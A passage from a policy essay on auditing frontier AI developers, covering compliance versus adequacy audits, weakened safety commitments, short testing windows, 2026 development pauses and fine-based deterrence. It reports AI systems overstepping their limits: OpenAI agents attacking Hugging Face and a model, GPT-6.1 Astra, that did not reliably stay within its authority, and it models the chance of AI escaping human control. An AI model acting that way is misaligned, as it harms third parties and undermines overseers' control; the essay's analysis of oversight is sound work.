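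Legislators may also settle the rules before anyone knows what a good AI audit looks like. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor register "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging auditors. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but, as Brundage and colleagues concede, no such standards for frontier AI are detailed enough yet.

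This objection is much stronger for audits of adequacy than for audits of compliance. Experts disagree about how to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer, and a law that required today's tests would soon be out of date. But auditors can check, without any new science, whether a committee met before a release, whether a safeguard was running on a given date, or whether a company published a report on time. A legislature can require those checks now and let a regulator revise the technical criteria as methods improve. SB 813 already requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly. Waiting would also leave auditors with less experience, because they learn by doing audits and cannot practise on companies that refuse to admit them.

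The hardest objection to answer is that a government may misuse its control over audits or lose interest in them. The US government blocked the UK's AI Security Institute from getting early access to models until October 2026. The institute depends on American companies for most of the frontier models it tests, so another government's decision could stop much of its work. A government that licenses verifiers could also revoke a verifier's licence to punish it for an awkward finding.

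The same dependence exists inside the United States. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the federal package would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed strong federal audits, developers would have one set of rules and the public would lose little. If it overrode the state laws but gave the Commerce Department no money or staff to license verifiers, there might be less checking than if Congress had done nothing. Illinois has a safer way to avoid duplicate audits. It would let a developer follow a federal law instead of the Illinois law, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

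Governments can reduce the political risk by giving any one official less control over the system. A law can require an audit every year, so no official has to order it, and a court can review any decision to revoke an auditor's licence. If one government ignored a published report, another state or country could still act on it. A small public team should be able to enter any large developer and repeat an auditor's work, but most audits could go ahead without that team or a minister's support.

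## What happens to an audit when waiting costs the developer money?

An honest auditor with a legal right to see everything may still not change what a developer does. The developer can rewrite a promise before she checks it, release the model before she finishes, or ignore her report because ignoring it costs less than waiting.

The documents Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, give an idea of what waiting costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. From about December it expects to pay one supplier of computing power, SpaceXAI, roughly $3.1 billion a month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, while its revenue depends largely on how much customers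 use the models. Anthropic therefore has to pay for the chips whether or not it has a new model to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. Executives who believe this will think they stand to lose far more from a month's delay than a month of extra sales.

### Changing the promise

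Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a reason unrelated to profit. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI mentions another reason, which is the pressure, described by Karnofsky, to declare that a model had not reached a threshold.

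The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI argues that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and later used the footnote, or dropped it openly and explained why. GovAI's researchers prefer the last option, although their first reaction to the new policy was negative. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the Risk Reports that came with it. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that admitting high risk in a report while defending a release will not have the same effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as abandoning many earlier commitments and as a reason to trust Anthropic less.

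Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was not escaping a pause that had become inconvenient. But this also means nobody saw whether it would keep its original promise if doing so became expensive.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a top research team.

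- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

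Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix on competitors.

OpenAI may be about to change its standard too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a planned revision of the Preparedness Framework that would extend its safeguards across training as well as release, so the new version may well be stricter. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Until a new version is published, an auditor would have to check OpenAI against a document that the company itself considers too narrow.

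### Why a compliance audit would pass the change

If Anthropic followed its own rules when it dropped its promise to pause, a compliance auditor would have to give it a clean report. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a record of what changed. From then on, the auditor would check the company against the new text, which no longer includes the promise. Anthropic's yearly outside review is limited to procedure, so it would not assess whether dropping the promise was justified either.

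An auditor who judges adequacy would ask whether following the new policy keeps risk acceptable. She might object that Anthropic can now release a model without the safeguards it once thought necessary. Or she might agree with Anthropic that a pause by one company wouldn't make the world safer. Her answer depends on whether she measures the total risk from Anthropic's models or only what they add to the risk from everyone else's. An adequacy audit requires someone outside the company to answer the question and give reasons, though the verdict may be no tougher.

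If her contract or the law allowed it, a compliance auditor could audit each model against the framework in force when its training began, so that a later change could not excuse an earlier decision. She could also list every promise the company has weakened since her last report. A notice period would help too, because Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object.

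Some promises are worded so loosely that a company doesn't need to rewrite them to get out of them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It is hard for an auditor to find that a company broke a promise when the company only promised to consider something. It is also often unclear who has the final say.

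### Promises that depend on competitors

Like Anthropic, some other developers make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks compared their own risk with that of competitors' models in some way. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

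OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is that dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce that it is relaxing them, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to back that up.

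Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it may adjust the security of a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this definition might exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because a terrorist who couldn't use one could use the other.

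The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, blocking him on yours may protect nobody, while the safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to know a lot before relying on this argument.

1. It has to know that the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not yet tell whether its own model had.
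2. It has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although the rival may keep some of them secret.
3. It has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The last step of the argument is the hardest to establish. For misuse, the argument works only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, more people using poorly protected models means more harm. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each of five developers runs a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but the chance that at least one model escapes is about 4.9%.

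These clauses can lower standards quickly, if one careless company gives the others an excuse, or slowly, through many small steps that each look reasonable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

A compliance auditor at OpenAI could check whether the company announced the change and wrote down its reasons, but she would need evidence from the rival to check whether its safeguards were weaker. An evaluator who works with several developers might have that evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for instance, drew on private information from more than one company. Such an evaluator could confirm or reject the comparison without disclosing how either company's safeguards work.

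Outside audits could also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that its competitors are being careful, but it currently has no good way to get that evidence. If one trusted organisation audited all the leading developers, each could know whether the others were being careful. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether every frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough.

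### Releasing before the testers finish

The outside testers who had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a quarter of the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. There are too few published figures to tell whether one week is typical. Internal reviews seem to have become shorter. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it had reviewed for six months.

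If developers release a major model about every 110 days, 20 working days is about a quarter of the time between releases. A developer could avoid much of the delay by letting testers start during training, but the testers would then have to repeat some tests on the final version. The problem may get worse as AI does more of the research. Anthropic has warned investors that it may develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

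A few extra days can make a big difference to an audit. If a release had depended on the Hugging Face investigation, and the investigation had been held to the two days first planned, OpenAI would have made its decision before the investigators had filled the gaps in their data.

Anthropic's external reviewers have more time but may finish too late to affect the company's decision. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide what to do next, then send the report to the board and the Trust. The reviewers get it within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days, so their criticism could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic wrote that it would try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but the executives might still have decided by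 then.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it postponed a launch because of an outside tester's finding. The closest case came in 2025, when Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic later released a version that it had trained further. Findings may also have unannounced effects, since a developer can fix a flaw without delaying the launch. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it.

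A developer could solve much of this problem by agreeing to two rules in advance. The testing period would begin only when the testers receive the version that the company intends to release, and the company would not release it until the testers have reported their findings. Without the second rule, the developer can refuse any request for more time. The company could allow exceptions for minor updates.

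### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that developers will wait without an auditor is what OpenAI did in the second half of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

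OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its models' activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

In September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not reliably stay within its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI never released it. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's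 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

Anthropic postponed a stage of training to strengthen its safeguards, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios investigation. Employees of Anthropic and another company told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt.

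These decisions cost OpenAI money, and it made them while competing fiercely with Anthropic and preparing to raise more funds. They are evidence against the claim that developers never put safety before a release date. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that a company's own researchers can stop a launch, which no outside tester is known to have done.

But the pauses are weaker evidence of how developers behave without outside scrutiny. OpenAI slowed down after its models had attacked another company, and its employees' earlier warnings had not been enough to make it do so. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and technology companies were then facing new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models.

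Paying customers would also have noticed the flaw in GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the flaw. It might not have had that reason if the model had instead made biological weapons slightly easier to build, because ordinary customers might still have been happy with it. OpenAI also had other products to sell during the delay, including GPT-6.1 Terra, for which it published a safety report on 26 October. A delay that left the company with nothing new to sell would be a harder test of its safety commitments.

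OpenAI set the standard, decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met it, and later decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had. An auditor could have made the pause more credible by using computing records to confirm that training had stopped, and by checking whether OpenAI had written down its conditions for resuming before it knew if it could meet them. Developers' willingness to hold back may also have limits that have not yet been reached. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators whatever other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

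### When it is cheaper to ignore the rules

Suppose a developer can either wait for an auditor to finish or break the rules and release its model now. If it cares only about money, it will wait when

*d* × *S* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that someone detects and proves the violation, *S* is what the developer then loses, and *G* is what it gains by not waiting.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, which is realistic given Anthropic's revenue. If a new model would raise that revenue by 13%, the developer would gain $400 million by not waiting four weeks to release it. The table shows how likely detection must be for waiting to be the cheaper choice.

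| What the developer loses if caught | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine | $1 million | Impossible: even certain detection is not enough |
| A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | Impossible |
| A fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | Above 33% |
| The same fine and $800 million in lost business | $2 billion | Above 20% |

A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation under the Illinois and New York laws, can never deter this developer by itself. A daily fine of $1 million would have to run for more than 400 days to deter it. A fine of 3% of turnover, which the EU can impose, is large enough if the chance of detection is greater than one in three.

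That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because detecting violations is useful only if the authorities act on them. If auditors find 60% of violations and the authorities punish half of those, the developer faces a 30% chance of a fine, which is slightly too low. The authorities may also impose less than the maximum fine. If the developer expects a fine of only $400 million, it loses nothing on average by breaking the rules, even if it is certain to be caught.

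Fines based on turnover grow with the size of the company, but not with the length of the delay. If fixing a problem takes 12 weeks instead of four, the gain from not waiting rises to $1.2 billion, as much as the whole fine. These fines are therefore better at deterring a company from skipping a short test than at making it wait months to fix a problem the auditor has found.

Audits help by raising *d*, the chance that a violation comes to light. If *d* is 10%, the developer must stand to lose more than $4 billion for waiting to pay. If regular audits raise *d* to 50%, a loss of just over $800 million is enough. But if the fine is only $1 million, even the most thorough audit can't make waiting pay.

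A regulator could also reduce *G*. If the law forbids a release until the auditor has reported, and a court can order the company to withdraw a model released before then, the company has little to gain from hurrying. Anyone can see whether a public release has gone ahead without a report. The rule is much harder to enforce for a model the company uses only internally, because outsiders may not know it exists.

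### What else could a developer lose?

A developer that ignores an auditor could also lose lawsuits, customers, its insurance or its reputation. Any of these losses could cost it more than a small fine, but there is little evidence yet of how large they are.

Anthropic has told investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit. Companies routinely list even unlikely risks before they sell shares, so this warning proves little. Four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reports, which suggests that investors forgive a good deal. OpenAI had postponed its own share listing until 2027, but it is unclear whether the attack contributed to the delay.

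**Liability.** Anthropic also warns that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. An ignored audit could make such a lawsuit easier to win, because the company could hardly claim the danger was unforeseen. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a company that introduces a safeguard and then weakens it because a competitor has none. They also argue that several companies could be liable when their models contribute to the same harm, as with a worker who develops cancer after breathing asbestos at mines run by five companies. Each company could argue that the others' asbestos would have made him ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

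Liability is a limited deterrent because lawsuits usually come after the harm and a company cannot pay more than it has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at about $131 billion, enough for almost any ordinary judgment but perhaps not for the damage from a pandemic. Unless audits are compulsory, liability could also discourage a company from commissioning them, since a critical report might end up as evidence in court.

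An insurer could charge more to a developer that ignores its auditors, so that a distant risk would cost the developer money every year. The German businessmen who founded a boiler association in the nineteenth century combined inspection with insurance in this way. There is little public evidence that insurers do the same for frontier AI. They would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and would probably cap what they pay.

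**Customers.** Businesses may leave a developer whose models take actions they weren't authorized to take, because some of the damage would fall on those businesses. OpenAI seems to expect customers to care about this, since it advertised GPT-6.2 Astra partly on how closely its work follows the user's directions. Customers have much less reason to leave over a danger mainly to other people. A large buyer such as a government could still require a good audit in its contracts, so the developer would risk losing that business without one.

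### How the arrangements hold up

Changing who pays the auditor removes only some of these pressures. An internal team can begin work long before an outsider, but it depends on a board that also wants the company to make money. A pooled fund can pay for months of testing, but it cannot stop a company from releasing its model in the first week of that testing. A state can impose penalties and delay a release, but only if legislators have given it powers proportionate to the sums at stake.

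| Who audits | When the developer weakens its promises | When a release is near | When the developer ignores a finding | What the arrangement most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Can object before the change, but only in private | Can start during training, but executives set the date | Can appeal only to the board | A board willing to delay a release on the team's evidence |
| Outside auditor paid by the company | Normally has to apply the new version | Gets the days that the contract allows | Can embarrass the company if the contract lets her publish | A right to publish what the company weakened, cut short or ignored |
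| Outside auditor paid by a pooled fund | Can criticise the change without risking her fee, and compare several developers | Can afford to work longer, but cannot hold back the release | Can publish, but cannot punish | A binding agreement by all the developers to give access and wait for the report |
| Auditor backed by the state | Can apply a legal minimum that the developer cannot rewrite, if the law sets one | Can make the developer wait, if the law requires a report before release | Can refer the case for a fine or a court order | Penalties larger than the gain from not waiting |
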